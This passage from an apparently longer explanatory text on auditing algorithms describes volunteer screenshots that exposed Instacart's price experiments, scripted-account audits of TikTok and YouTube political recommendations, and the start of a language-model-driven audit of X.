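Some people already avoid such material. When asked to find a picture of a beautiful woman, one of DeVos's participants searched only for "women", fearing that the full phrase would bring up mostly white women and swimsuit models. The participant avoided an unpleasant page but, as a result, didn't test the full phrase.

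Paying participants addresses part of the objection. DeVos and colleagues paid $5 per diary report, up to $30, but participants sent more than seven on average, so some of the work was unpaid. They paid separately for the interviews and workshops. Alexander and colleagues paid about $19 an hour.

Paying auditors does not make the material less upsetting. An AI assistant could at least write the offensive test questions, so that nobody has to invent them. Park and colleagues mention the psychological burden on auditors as a reason to automate some of the work, but their trial measured the failures students found, not how the students felt afterward. The students also still had to read the chatbot's answers, a task Park and colleagues deliberately left to people.

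## How 437 volunteers uncovered Instacart's price experiments

Someone who asks an image generator for ten doctors can see that all ten are men, but a shopper can't tell from one price whether other customers are charged the same. If a shopping app charges one customer $2.99 for corn flakes and another $3.69, each sees an ordinary price and has no reason to complain until somebody compares the two screens.

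Instacart takes grocery orders for chains such as Safeway and Costco, and usually sends a gig worker into the store to fill them. In 2022 it bought Eversight, a company whose software runs price experiments. According to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), Instacart had offered price testing to retailers since 2023. It advertised on its website that the software could raise a store's grocery sales by 1% to 3%. It assured retailers that shoppers would not know they were in an experiment and that the price changes were negligible for each shopper.

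In September 2025, three American organizations tested this from outside: the product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, and the nonprofit news outlet More Perfect Union. Groundwork Collaborative described the method and results that December in *Same Cart, Different Price*.

### How the design ruled out ordinary price differences

The researchers ran one test at each of five stores: a Safeway in Seattle, two Safeways in Washington, D.C., and Target stores in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and North Canton, Ohio. For four of the tests, volunteers joined an hour-long video call. Researchers helped them open an Instacart account, choose the store and fill a cart with the same 18 to 20 products. At the end of the call, the volunteers sent in screenshots of the prices and answered a survey about themselves, without buying anything.

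Each rule removed an ordinary reason for two people to see different prices. Grocery chains charge more in some branches than in others, so everyone in a test used the same branch. Prices change over time, so everyone shopped at the same time. The list specified brands and sizes, which kept anyone from comparing a small box of cereal with a large one. Delivery might have added costs that depended on a shopper's address, so Safeway volunteers chose pickup and Target volunteers entered the store's own address as the delivery address. The researchers left out taxes and service fees. They asked for screenshots so that they could check the store, product and price without relying on what volunteers remembered or typed.

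The volunteers on the calls were scattered across the country, and apps can often detect a phone's location, so location might have explained the price differences. For the fifth test, the researchers gathered people in a conference room about a mile from one of the Washington Safeways. The results looked just like those of the online tests, so location is unlikely to be the explanation.

### Why only 193 submissions counted

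The researchers used 193 of the 437 submissions (44%), 179 from the video calls and 14 from the conference room. Some people did not want to open an Instacart account or had trouble with the screenshots. Others could not find a product in the app or sent pictures with items missing. Several had chosen the wrong quantity or the wrong store, such as a Target in Minneapolis.

These problems had little to do with what Instacart charged, so discarding the submissions probably did not create the price differences. Keeping them could have introduced false differences. In one error, the 18-ounce box of Cheerios was picked instead of the 8.9-ounce box, which would have looked like a much higher price for the same cereal. But the exclusions limit what anyone can say about the whole group. CBS News' *Instacart's AI-enabled pricing may bump up your grocery costs* reported that all 437 participants had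 been exposed to price experiments, but the analysis covers fewer than half of them.

### What the screenshots showed

About 74% of the grocery items had more than one price. Among those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Washington Safeway, a dozen Lucerne eggs had five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. The store-brand corn flakes cost $2.99, $3.49 or $3.69, so the highest price was 23% above the lowest.

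Price differences on single items partly cancel out over a whole basket, because a shopper may get a high price for eggs and a low one for crackers. Groundwork Collaborative puts the average variation in basket totals at about 7%, and the totals it gives for the five stores allow a rough check of that figure.

| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
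| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

The gaps in the table average 6.3%, a little less than the published figure.

The totals also formed clusters. In Saint Paul, nearly every volunteer belonged to one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. About a quarter of the volunteers saw the lowest total and 5% saw the highest. Software appears to have assigned each shopper to one of several price lists. Clerical errors would not have repeated across whole baskets, and a price change during the call would have split the volunteers into two groups, before and after, rather than seven. The lists with higher totals did not have higher prices for every item. One shopper whose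 basket had the lowest total saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots.

Some items had one selling price but several "original" prices. Everyone at the Seattle Safeway could buy Premium saltines for $3.99, but the crossed-out price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69, so the discount looked bigger to some shoppers than to others.

The figures don't show which price was standard. In Seattle, 62% of volunteers saw Wheat Thins at $4.89, the highest of four prices, and 8% saw them at $3.99, the lowest. Instacart said that most customers see a standard price, while some see slightly higher or lower ones. If the standard price was $4.89, 38% of these shoppers were offered a discount, but if it was $3.99, 92% were overcharged. The researchers did not study prices inside the stores, which might have shown which price was standard. Gardner and Gedye (2026) respond to Instacart's statement in *Same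 Cart Different Price*, slides for a United Nations working group, with the finding that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. That finding comes only from the basket totals in Seattle, and it does not contradict Instacart, since a standard price can be higher than the lowest one.

The most widely repeated figure was a yearly cost of $1,200. Instacart estimates that groceries cost $363 per person per month, which comes to $17,424 a year for four adults. Seven percent of that is $1,220. The figure is extrapolated from about 20 products on a few days in September. It assumes that a family buys all its groceries through Instacart, that price tests affect every order as much as they affected these baskets, and that the family always gets the highest total rather than the lowest. A family that moved between price groups at random would lose less. The shopping lists were also mostly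 packaged food, and the only fresh produce was an apple and a bag of carrots.

### How many volunteers such a test needs

Two screenshots are enough to prove that a price differs. Finding every price takes more people. Suppose 5% of shoppers see a certain price and 40 volunteers take part. Each volunteer has a 95% chance of not seeing that price. If Instacart assigns prices independently, the chance that all 40 miss it is 0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times:

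0.95^40 ≈ 0.13

The test would therefore miss the price about 13% of the time. With 14 volunteers, the number of usable submissions from the conference room, it would miss the price 49% of the time. To keep that risk below 5%, an organizer needs 59 volunteers.

These numbers are close to the real ones. The four online tests averaged about 45 usable submissions each. In Saint Paul, 5% of the volunteers, probably two or three people, saw the highest total. If one of them had dropped off the call and another had photographed the wrong store, the researchers might have reported a smaller gap.

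A small sample may miss some prices, which can only lead an audit to understate the number of prices and the gap between the highest and lowest. The reported share of shoppers who see each price, however, could be too high or too low. If two of 45 volunteers see a price, the 95% confidence interval for its true share runs from about 1% to 15%.

In November 2025 the researchers ran a broader but shallower check, in which 88 volunteers looked up two products at 15 retailers. They found similar price differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts Farmers Market. Because the check covered just two products, it could easily have missed a retailer that was testing prices on only some of its products.

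### Whether the prices were random or personal

The study showed that people saw different prices, but not why each person saw the price they did. One possible explanation is surveillance pricing, in which a company sets each person's price using personal data such as income or past purchases. Another is an A/B test that assigns prices at random. Either could have produced different prices for people sitting in the same room.

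The researchers used the survey answers to look for signs of personal pricing. They compared the average prices seen by different groups, such as men and women, and checked whether the gaps were larger than chance would explain. They also used regressions, which estimate how well one trait predicts the price when the others stay the same. The first set included only how often people had used Instacart, and the second added age, income, gender and race. They ran the regressions on basket totals and on single items, and for single items they compared only shoppers looking at the same product. All the differences were small and statistically insignificant.

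That result suggests that those traits don't have a large effect on prices, but it doesn't rule out personal pricing. With 193 people spread over five stores, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The researchers didn't collect shopping histories in the Safeway tests, so the analysis of those histories covers only the two Target stores. Instacart may also know things about its customers that the survey didn't ask about. For example, its website told retailers and brands that they could target offers by a customer's distance from a competing store.

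Instacart never denied running price experiments. It said that it assigned customers at random to test groups by product category and location, without using personal or demographic data. In *The Truth About Pricing Tests on Instacart*, it accused its critics of confusing short-term randomized A/B tests with surveillance pricing. Gardner and Gedye pointed to patents held by Instacart and Eversight that mention purchase history, age and household income. Instacart replied that patents use broad language to keep options open. That is plausible, since a patent describes what a company could do and provides little evidence of how Instacart set prices in September.

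The clusters are consistent with Instacart's account, but also with a system that sorted people by their data. An outsider could learn more by opening many accounts that differ in only one trait, or by repeating the test with the same volunteers to see whether anyone repeatedly ends up in the most expensive group. Instacart's records would show directly how it assigned customers.

The answer might not matter to many customers. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) describes a survey of 2,240 American adults. Among those who had used Instacart in the past year, 72% did not want it to charge people different prices for any reason, which would rule out random tests too.

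### The end of the price tests and the new laws

The findings appeared on December 9, 2025. A week later, Consumer Reports (2025) asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, to investigate, and attached a petition with 41,990 signatures. On December 17, Reuters reported that the FTC had sent Instacart a formal demand for information about Eversight. Instacart's shares fell about 10% in after-hours trading, according to Inside Retail's *FTC reportedly probing Instacart's controversial AI pricing tool*. The FTC would not confirm an investigation but said it was "disturbed" by the press accounts. That same week, Instacart and the FTC reached a $60 million settlement over delivery fees and free trials, not the price tests.

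On December 22, 13 days after publication, Instacart ended all tests of item prices on its platform. It said that two families who shop for the same items at the same time from the same store now see the same prices. The trials of WeAudit and IndieLabel had not shown any such effect on a product. Instacart also faced pressure from the press, at least 12 members of Congress and worried investors, so it is impossible to say how much the screenshots would have achieved alone.

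After the change, retailers and food brands may still test promotions and discounts on different shoppers, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Two people can therefore still pay different amounts if only one of them gets a coupon. Instacart had also told the researchers that brands may use behavioral data to decide on discounts and promotional offers, so personal data is more likely to play a part in the tests that remain than in those that ended.

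Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not dictate prices on the platform. Instacart then acknowledged that it scraped Target's public prices and added a charge to cover its own costs. During the audit, Instacart was testing how large that charge should be.

In January 2026, New York's attorney general demanded Instacart's pricing agreements with retailers and brands. The state has required companies since November 2025 to tell customers clearly when an algorithm uses their personal data to set a price, and the attorney general complained that Instacart had buried its notice behind fine print. Instacart believed it complied fully with the law, according to *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests* (Godoy, 2026). On January 27, California's attorney general began a broader investigation of individualized prices. In *Amidst uncertainty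 from FTC states zero in on dynamic and algorithmic pricing*, the law firm Wiley links that investigation to the attention the Instacart findings had attracted.

Maryland passed the first state law against surveillance pricing of food in April, and it took effect on October 1. The law forbids large food stores and grocery delivery services from using personal data to charge an individual more (Bershteyn, Lent and colleagues, 2026, *Maryland Becomes the First State to Restrict Surveillance Pricing*). A violation can cost up to $10,000, or $25,000 for repeat offenders, but only the state can enforce the law. It exempts loyalty programs, promotional offers and prices for which customers agree to share data. Connecticut followed in June with a ban on using personally identifiable data to customize prices (Silverstein, 2026, *Connecticut becomes second state to regulate dynamic pricing*). New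 Jersey passed a ban for groceries in July, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026).

Consumer Reports said Maryland's law had too many loopholes to protect shoppers. Other critics, whose arguments DLA Piper (2026) summarizes, objected that nobody had observed the supposed harm in a market as competitive as groceries. The Instacart study does not refute this second objection, because it did not find that personal data affected anyone's price. If Instacart's tests were random, as the company says, Maryland's ban on using personal data would probably not have covered them. The audit helped draw attention to surveillance pricing, but legislators in several states had introduced bills against it before the findings came out.

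The FTC may be able to settle the factual question. On October 28, 2026, it ordered nine companies, including Instacart and Target, to explain how they set prices, and some of them to explain how they set workers' pay (FTC, 2026). Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, reports that the agency wants to know whether prices vary with personal data or loyalty program membership. Each company has 45 days from receiving the order to reply, and the FTC can go to court if one refuses. The orders are part of a general market study and do not accuse any company of breaking the law. When the FTC issued them, it had announced no findings against any of the nine.

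### Who volunteers, and what software can collect for them

Consumer Reports recruited members who had taken part in one of its projects, and also advertised on social media. More Perfect Union recruited from its own audience. The sign-up page, Consumer Reports' *Grocery Pricing*, said that Instacart had an AI pricing tool and that the meetings would investigate it. The volunteers were therefore unusually interested in the subject. They also had to manage a video call, a shopping app and a set of screenshots at once.

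This hardly affects the main finding. Expecting a high price does not make the app display one, and a difference in the price of the same eggs is real even if the two people who saw it are unusual. The makeup of the group matters more for the percentages. Some volunteers opened an account just for the test, and if Instacart treated new customers differently, the shares in each price group would not match those among regular shoppers. It matters most for the search for personal pricing, because the study could not detect discrimination against types of customers who were barely represented among the volunteers.

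Volunteers can also contribute without a set task. In 2020 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, released RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. More than 37,000 people installed it, and by 2021 they had reported 3,362 videos, 71% of which YouTube had recommended to them. The reports had the same weakness as the tweets about the cropping tool, because they left out most of the recommendations that bothered nobody.

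For a second study in 2022, Mozilla had the extension record recommendations automatically, and it collected more than half a billion from about 22,700 people. The extension also added a button for rejecting a video. Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers to groups, and the button sent YouTube a different signal for each group, such as a dislike or a request to stop recommending the channel. For a control group, it sent nothing. This let Mozilla estimate the effect of each signal while volunteers browsed as usual. Compared with the control group, a dislike prevented about 12% of similar unwanted recommendations, and a request to stop recommending the channel prevented about 43%.

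To get a more representative panel than volunteers alone would provide, The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, paid more than a thousand people to take part in its Citizen Browser project. It recruited them to resemble the American population and had them log in to Facebook through a desktop program that regularly saved what Facebook showed them. In January 2021 the newsroom reported that Facebook was still recommending political groups to panelists after promising to stop. Payment and careful recruitment made the panel more varied, but it still left out people who would not let journalists see their Facebook feed even for pay.

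In the Instacart study, passive collection through a browser extension could have shown over several months whether the same families kept getting the higher prices, and volunteers wouldn't have needed to take screenshots correctly. But in ordinary use, two people seldom look at the same product from the same store at the same moment, so without the video calls, the researchers could have fairly compared few of the prices they collected. A browser extension also can't record what people do in a phone app.

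The Instacart volunteers gave up relatively little privacy. The researchers had written the shopping list, so the screenshots did not show what anyone normally eats, although the survey did ask about income and race. An extension that reads a social media feed collects far more, including posts by friends who never agreed to take part. Facebook cited privacy in 2021 when it shut down the accounts of the New York University researchers behind Ad Observer, an extension that collected political advertisements. An auditor can limit the intrusion by deciding in advance which details the software needs. Software for a study of grocery prices could save the product, store, price and time, and discard the rest of the page before anything leaves the volunteer's computer.

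## Scripted accounts that measured TikTok's political recommendations

Researchers who run their own accounts don't need to see any volunteer's private feed, and they decide exactly what each account watches. In 2024 a team at New York University Abu Dhabi used scripted accounts to run a sock-puppet audit of TikTok. Their paper, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), compared what TikTok recommended to accounts that had watched Democratic videos with what it recommended to those that had watched Republican ones.

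TikTok opens on its "For You" feed, where an algorithm picks nearly all the videos, so whom a user follows matters less than on other platforms. In early 2024 the US Congress was debating whether to ban the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's own account of the project, reports that almost nobody had systematically tested whether the feed treated Democrats and Republicans alike. The same team had audited YouTube in 2023 and found that its political recommendations leaned left.

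### How the audit worked

Every week from April 30 to November 4, 2024, the team created 21 accounts with a stated age of 22 to 24 and gave each its own phone. The accounts formed seven groups of three. Six groups each combined a party with one of three locations: New York, which votes reliably Democratic; Texas, which votes reliably Republican; and Georgia, where elections are close. The seventh group, also in Georgia, started with no political history and served as the control.

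On the first day, each partisan account watched up to 400 videos from channels that supported its party, for one minute each. The team had compiled 54 such channels and paired Democratic with Republican ones that had similar numbers of followers and likes, so that neither party's accounts would start with more popular material. For the next six days, each account watched the videos in its For You feed for up to ten seconds each, while the team recorded the recommendations. Then the team wiped the phones and started again with new accounts.

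### Why 567 runs became 323

The team ran 21 accounts a week for 27 weeks, a total of 567 runs, but used only 323 of them (57%). TikTok suspended some accounts as suspected bots, and some phones lost their internet connection. The phones assigned to Texas went offline in late July and early August, soon after Joe Biden left the race, when nobody on the team was available to fix them.

To keep lost runs from removing more evidence from one side than the other, the team matched Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week and cut each pair to equal length. If one account had recorded 900 recommendations and its partner 600, the analysis used the first 600 from each. Equal length matters because the accounts saw a burst of political videos after the first day and fewer as the week went on, so a short run would look more political than a long one.

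The team also dropped pairs that had recorded too few videos. Its preregistration, a public plan filed before the analysis, set the minimum at 500 videos per account. The team later lowered this to 150, explaining that it had overestimated how many videos the accounts would watch. An account with 150 videos contributes little, since only about 40 of them would have had a transcript to analyze. But most of the 323 runs must have met the original minimum, because they averaged about 880 videos and none exceeded about 1,200.

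The losses were uneven across states. Georgia had 131 runs left and New York had 108, but Texas had only 84, which came from 18 of the 27 weeks.

### How three language models labeled the videos

The accounts received 284,093 recommendations of 176,252 different videos, too many for people to watch. The team downloaded English transcripts and gave them to three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. Each model classified whether a video was political, whether it concerned the election or its main figures, and whether it was pro-Democratic, anti-Democratic, pro-Republican, anti-Republican or neutral. The team used the majority classification. At least two models agreed on the political stance of 89.4% of the videos.

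To check the models' labels, three political science students independently labeled 500 randomly chosen transcripts, and the team compared the students' majority labels with the models'. This check doesn't catch errors caused by information missing from the transcripts, such as a sarcastic tone or an unflattering picture. In a separate exercise, the students agreed with one another more often when they watched the videos. The models' majority vote also protects less against error than a vote among three independent models would, because two of the models came from the same company and could share an error and outvote the third.

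The labels don't distinguish a Republican attack on the Democrats from one by the Democrats' own left wing. A progressive who criticized Biden over the war in Gaza would presumably count as anti-Democratic, and the analysis treated every anti-Democratic video as Republican-aligned. This may have affected the results. In an earlier version of the paper, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Gaza and foreign policy were among the topics on which Democratic accounts saw the largest share of videos from the "other side", at 57% and 59%.

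Only 40,264 of the different videos (22.8%) had a transcript, and the main analysis excluded the rest. To check the effect of this exclusion, the team drew 2,000 videos without transcripts from the recommendations to each party's accounts, and the students watched them. These videos were political much less often, so an estimate based on transcripts alone would overstate how political the whole feed was. Among the political videos, the balance between the parties did not differ significantly from that in the main analysis. This makes the comparison between parties more trustworthy, though a sample with few political videos could miss a modest difference. Videos in Spanish and other languages remained outside the analysis.

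In the end, the partisan findings depend on 7,767 different videos with a clear stance, about 4% of those the accounts saw.

### The gaps between Democratic and Republican accounts

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos favoring their own side than Democratic accounts did (11.8% in the paper's results section). Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos favoring the opposing side than Republican accounts did. The difference in same-side videos was statistically significant in all three states.

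These figures appear to be percentage points, because the relative difference was much larger. Praise for the opposing party was about equally rare for both groups, at 2.9% of political recommendations for Democratic accounts and 2.3% for Republican ones. Attacks on the account's own party made up 14.2% of political recommendations for Democratic accounts, more than twice the 5.8% for Republican ones.

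Both groups saw more attacks than praise. The opposing videos shown to Democratic accounts were mostly about immigration, crime and foreign policy, while abortion was the main topic of those shown to Republican accounts. A similar imbalance appeared in how often the candidates' own videos reached the other party's accounts. According to the earlier version of the paper, 27% of recommendations of Donald Trump's videos went to Democratic accounts, while 15% of recommendations of Kamala Harris's videos went to Republican accounts.

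The sample is effectively smaller than the number of recommendations suggests. An account's recommendations depend on what it watched earlier, so 880 videos from one account provide much less information than one video from each of 880 accounts. The main regression accounted for this by treating videos from the same account or the same week as related.

### Whether popularity or the starting videos explain the gaps

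If Republican videos were more popular, an algorithm that promoted popular videos would show more of them to everyone. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues simulated feeds that depended only on popularity. For each week, they drew a random sample from the videos that the accounts had seen so far, giving videos with more likes a greater chance of selection. They repeated the draw 100 times, and did the same for comments, plays, shares, followers and various combinations.

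In the real feeds, the Republican-aligned share of videos exceeded the Democratic-aligned share by about 20 percentage points. None of the simulations produced a gap close to that size, and many leaned Democratic. The main text counts 48 simulations and the methods section 39, but both report the same result. In the earlier version of the paper, the best combination of likes, comments, plays and shares accounted for only 5.7% of the gap. A hidden measure of popularity could explain the whole gap only if it favored Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as that combination did.

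The team considers such a measure unlikely. But TikTok has an important one that it doesn't publish, how long people watch each video, and people may watch an infuriating video to the end without liking it. The simulations also drew from videos that TikTok had already recommended to the accounts, so they can't show what else the algorithm could have chosen.

A more awkward explanation is that the Democratic and Republican accounts watched different kinds of channels on the first day of each run. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels belonged more often to independent creators. TikTok may therefore have recommended politicians to one group and influencers to the other. If influencers on TikTok are mostly Republican, or post more partisan videos, this alone could give Republican accounts more same-side material. The Republican starting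 videos also contained somewhat more attacks, but the difference was not significant, and the share of attacks an account watched on the first day did not predict how many it saw later. Matching channels by followers and likes did not correct for the difference between politicians and influencers, which the paper lists as a limitation.

The team also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report that their feeds had shifted toward their own party. This fits the audit but supports it only weakly, because the sample was 55% Republican, people's memories of a feed are unreliable, and the question covered the year from March 2024 until the survey. Trump had won by the time of the survey, which could have changed anyone's feed.

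### What the skew says about intent

Several causes would look the same from outside. Someone at TikTok could have adjusted the algorithm to favor Republicans. An algorithm built to hold attention could have learned that attacks on Democrats keep young viewers watching. Or creators could have posted more such attacks, leaving more of them to recommend. The team says it cannot distinguish between these causes from its data, and it does not accuse TikTok of deliberate bias. Over the 27 weeks, both groups of accounts saw more and more of their own side, while the Republican advantage stayed roughly stable, with no sign of a sudden change mid-campaign.

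Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, ran a nonpolitical experiment with accounts that responded in the same way to videos about gaming and videos about food. When an account pursued both interests, gaming settled at about 49% of its feed and food at 18%. The supply of videos, or the way other users respond to them, could produce such a gap without any TikTok policy against food, and the same forces act on political videos.

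Many creators believe that TikTok "shadow bans" them, hiding their posts without telling them. Hazem Ibrahim, who led the election audit, later examined one apparent shadow ban in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) and found that a more engaged audience explained it better than suppression did.

A skew can matter even if nobody intended it, because it still affects which videos new users see. But the audit measured only which videos appeared, not whether they changed anyone's opinion or vote.

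### Whether scripted accounts behave like people

The accounts in the election audit were poor imitations of voters. They were a week old and never liked a video or followed anyone. After the first day, they watched every video for ten seconds, whether it praised their party or attacked it. A real Democrat might swipe away an attack on the party immediately, which would probably lead to fewer attacks in the feed, or watch it angrily to the end, which might lead to more. The ten-second rule could also have sent TikTok unintended signals, because an account would finish a nine-second video but abandon a two-minute one. If one party's videos were shorter, the accounts supporting that party would have looked more interested.

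The audit is therefore best understood as a measure of what TikTok recommends to a new user after one day of partisan viewing. It provides little evidence about a feed shaped over several years.

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), the largest study of this kind, made similar compromises. It ran 100,000 artificial users on YouTube. Each watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right, for 50 minutes in total. The researchers then looked at the homepage and followed a trail of "up next" recommendations from a starting video.

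To place so many videos on a political scale, they looked at who had shared each one on Twitter. They counted how often those people followed well-known accounts on the left (*L*) and on the right (*R*), and calculated the slant as

(R − L) / (R + L)

A video whose sharers followed 30 accounts on the right and 10 on the left would score +0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1.

YouTube mostly recommended videos that agreed with what the account had watched. The first video on the homepage was very left for 58% of the very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Recommendations became only slightly more extreme along a trail. At most 2.5% came from channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, but more than a third of the accounts encountered at least one such video. Both figures can be true because an account with a 1% chance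 of encountering such a video at each recommendation has about a 40% chance of encountering at least one in 50.

These accounts followed whatever YouTube recommended, which real people don't do, so they can show that YouTube recommends a video but not that anyone would choose to watch it. Other researchers who studied records of what real YouTube users watched had found little evidence that the algorithm drives people toward radical videos. Haroon and colleagues attribute these conflicting results to differences in method. Accounts without any viewing history cannot show how YouTube treats a person with one, while records of real viewing mix the algorithm's suggestions with the user's own choices.

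The researchers did not sign in to their accounts, so they didn't have to verify 100,000 phone numbers. Chandio and colleagues, whose experiments showed how much a YouTube audit depends on its starting video, also tested this shortcut. They found that auditors could use browser cookies instead of real accounts, and stop videos partway through, without spoiling the results.

### Testing an audit on a simulated platform

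Nobody outside the company knows exactly what a real platform's algorithm does, so when two audits conflict, it is hard to tell which is wrong. *Auditing the audits* (2024) used a simulated version of Twitter whose algorithm the researchers knew. They trained models on feed records donated by volunteers to predict what a person would like or repost. They then generated two feeds for each of 6,363 French accounts, one ranked by predicted engagement and one chronological, and audited them in different ways.

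The number of people an account followed changed the results considerably. With accounts that followed between 10 and 100 others, an auditor would find posts with a median age of 4.8 hours in the ranked feed and 2.8 hours in the chronological one, a difference of two hours. With realistic numbers of followed accounts, the median ages were 4.5 hours and 47 minutes respectively, a difference nearly twice as large. Reading too little of the feed instead exaggerated the difference in author variety. Among the top ten posts, the ranked feed seemed 40% less varied in its authors than the chronological one, but the figure was 30% for sessions of realistic length.

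How an auditor groups users can change the audit's conclusion. The researchers measured amplification, which is how much more often a kind of content appears in a ranked feed than in a chronological one. The ranking algorithm only predicted likes and reposts, and when the researchers divided users by political leaning, each group mainly saw more of its own side. Far-left users, for example, saw 42% more posts from Communist politicians and 31% fewer from the governing centrists. Over all users together, however, posts by far-right members of parliament appeared about 70% more often in the ranked feed, and right-wing politicians gained more than left-wing ones. An auditor who saw only the combined results might conclude that the algorithm favored the right.

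In one exception, far-left users also saw more of some far-right politicians, apparently because both were hostile to elites. A similar overlap could have led TikTok to recommend anti-Democratic videos to Democratic accounts, because a left-wing viewer and a Trump supporter might enjoy the same attack on Democratic leaders.

The TikTok audit did avoid the error of lumping everyone together, since it reported Democratic and Republican accounts separately.

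### Cloned accounts and the "Not Interested" button

Two scripted accounts with identical instructions soon have different histories because TikTok shows them different videos from the start. If their feeds later differ, the cause may be a video shown to only one of them. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by copying one account's viewing history into several new accounts, then having each clone behave differently. Because the clones shared a history, any consistent difference that followed would come from the new behavior or from chance.

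The researchers first checked that TikTok treated cloned accounts like the original. One account watched cooking videos, and they copied its history to four clones. In the next 200 recommendations, the clones and the original had statistically indistinguishable shares of cooking videos. All five accounts had much larger shares than three accounts without a history.

The main experiment tested how much control users have over their feeds. In the first phase, an account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 recommendations, watching only videos on that topic. In the second phase, clones of the account tried to remove the topic from their feeds. Some skipped every video on it, while others marked each one "Not Interested", an option in a menu that many users may never open. In the third phase, some clones went back to watching videos on the topic.

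In a preliminary test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feeds of accounts that kept watching them. Skipping them cut this share to 16%, and marking them "Not Interested" cut it to 4.75%, about the same as for an account with no history.

The full experiment had five runs for each of three topics. The last two columns count the runs in which an account that returned to the topic got significantly more of it than an account that kept rejecting it.

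| Topic | Share of feed after showing interest | Share without showing interest | Returned after skipping | Returned after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Even one return in five runs could be a problem for someone trying to stop gambling. But the scripted accounts behaved more narrowly than a real user would. Each had one interest, rejected it for 200 videos without picking up another, and never liked or shared anything. Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users would get the same percentages.

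The effect of skipping also helps explain why the share of political videos in the election audit fell after the first day, once the accounts had stopped showing any special interest in politics. Cloning could also help with the problem of the starting channels. Researchers could give several clones the same history, have some watch officeholders and others watch influencers from the same party, and see whether the feeds diverge.

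### How quickly TikTok responds to an interest

For the gaming and food accounts that Baumann and colleagues ran, a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, read each video's description and hashtags as it came up and decided whether the video matched the account's interest. If it did, the account always watched the video again, liked it and followed the creator. The model only sorted the videos, whereas in the audit of X by Morosini and colleagues, a language model also chose how to react.

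The researchers used a statistical test to find when matching videos suddenly became more common in each run. On average this happened after about 66 videos for gaming accounts, 140 for food accounts and 93 for accounts with both interests. Over the whole run, matching videos made up 67% of the feed for gaming and 52% for food. The published version of *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026) adds that the variety of hashtags fell sharply as the share of matching videos rose. The paper calls the increase amplification, but it compared the feed with the same feed before the change or with the feeds of accounts that had a different interest, not with a chronological feed.

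These times suggest that a first day of up to 400 videos was long enough for TikTok to recognize a partisan account, although the election accounts gave weaker signals because they only watched videos. The times also mean that an auditor who records only a new account's first 50 recommendations could miss most of the effect.

### The end of the data collection

Platforms look for artificial accounts and close them, even those used for research. The team running the election audit left out control groups in New York and Texas because running more phones at once would have made suspensions more likely.

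The team had planned to collect data until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but TikTok increased its efforts to detect bots after November 11, 2024, and the team could not continue. The audit therefore can't show whether the skew disappeared after the election, which would have been useful evidence about its cause. Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, ran about 200 accounts around the same election and collected more than 217,000 different videos to study how an account's interests affected the news and politics it was shown. Other researchers can check the analysis in either audit, but they can't collect the 2024 recommendations again.

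## Accounts run by a language model that audited the feed of X

The TikTok audit analyzed data up to the day before the 2024 American election. On election day, November 5, Morosini and colleagues from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University began a 24-day audit of X in which a language model, GPT-4o, decided how each account reacted to each post. They wanted the accounts to behave less mechanically than scripted ones, and they wanted to find out whether X responds to who a user is or only to what the user does.

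### Separating a user's traits from the user's behavior

If a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old see different posts on X, the platform may be using their ages, or it may be responding to differences in which posts they like and whom they follow. An auditor who studies volunteers can't easily separate these explanations, because people's habits vary with age. Scripted accounts often have the same problem, since researchers tend to write different scripts for younger and older users.

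Morosini and colleagues define the quantity they want to measure as

Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

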